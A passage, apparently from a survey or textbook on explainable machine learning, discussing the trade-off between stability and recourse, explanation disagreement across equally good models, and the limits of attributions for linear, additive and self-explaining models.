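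There are several ways to handle the conflict between stability and recourse. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier, the nearest acceptable input is unique and varies continuously with x. When users can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for having both: each input that needs a direction can be assigned one that works, with no contact between regions assigned different directions. A method can also return every direction that works. For x², a user near zero would then learn that increasing and decreasing x both work. Another option is to accept jumps in the advice. These may occur only on a thin boundary, but everyone close to it has near neighbours who receive very different advice. If only one property can be kept, Fokkema and colleagues choose recourse, because the purpose of the advice is to help the user.

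### Which results apply to intrinsic explanations?

The choice among equally good models affects intrinsic explanations as much as post-hoc ones. The models f = x1 and g = x2 are completely transparent, but their exact explanations still disagree. Restricting the model class avoids this conflict only if training always selects the same model from the class. For example, penalizing the squared weights of a linear model leaves a single best solution, which gives exact copies of a feature equal weights. This stability comes from training, and no explanation method applied afterwards could have produced it.

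The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply when the class of models is restricted enough. In a linear model, dividing the attribution of feature j by xj − x′j gives its weight, provided the two values differ, and the user can predict the effect of any change in the feature from that weight. The models in the proof are additive, so if the curves of an additive model can take any shape, the user cannot infer a curve's slope at x from its height there. But the user of an additive model can also see the whole curve. From the curve of x², the user can see that moving either way from zero raises the output, which no single number at zero can convey. Günther and colleagues have a similar result for additive models. The heights at x are uninformative if the curves come from deep trees, but the full curves determine every prediction.

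Self-explaining networks have no fixed curve to draw for each feature, because each coefficient can depend on every feature. If a single feature x is used as its own concept, its contribution θ(x)·x equals the prediction, so a user cannot infer from it how the output would change. Coefficients close to the gradient do describe the slope at x, and they are also informative about nearby inputs if there is a known limit on how fast the gradient changes. But the recourse theorem concerns smoothly varying coefficients like these. For example, the gradient of x² is zero at x = 0, so a user who takes it as advice would leave x unchanged.
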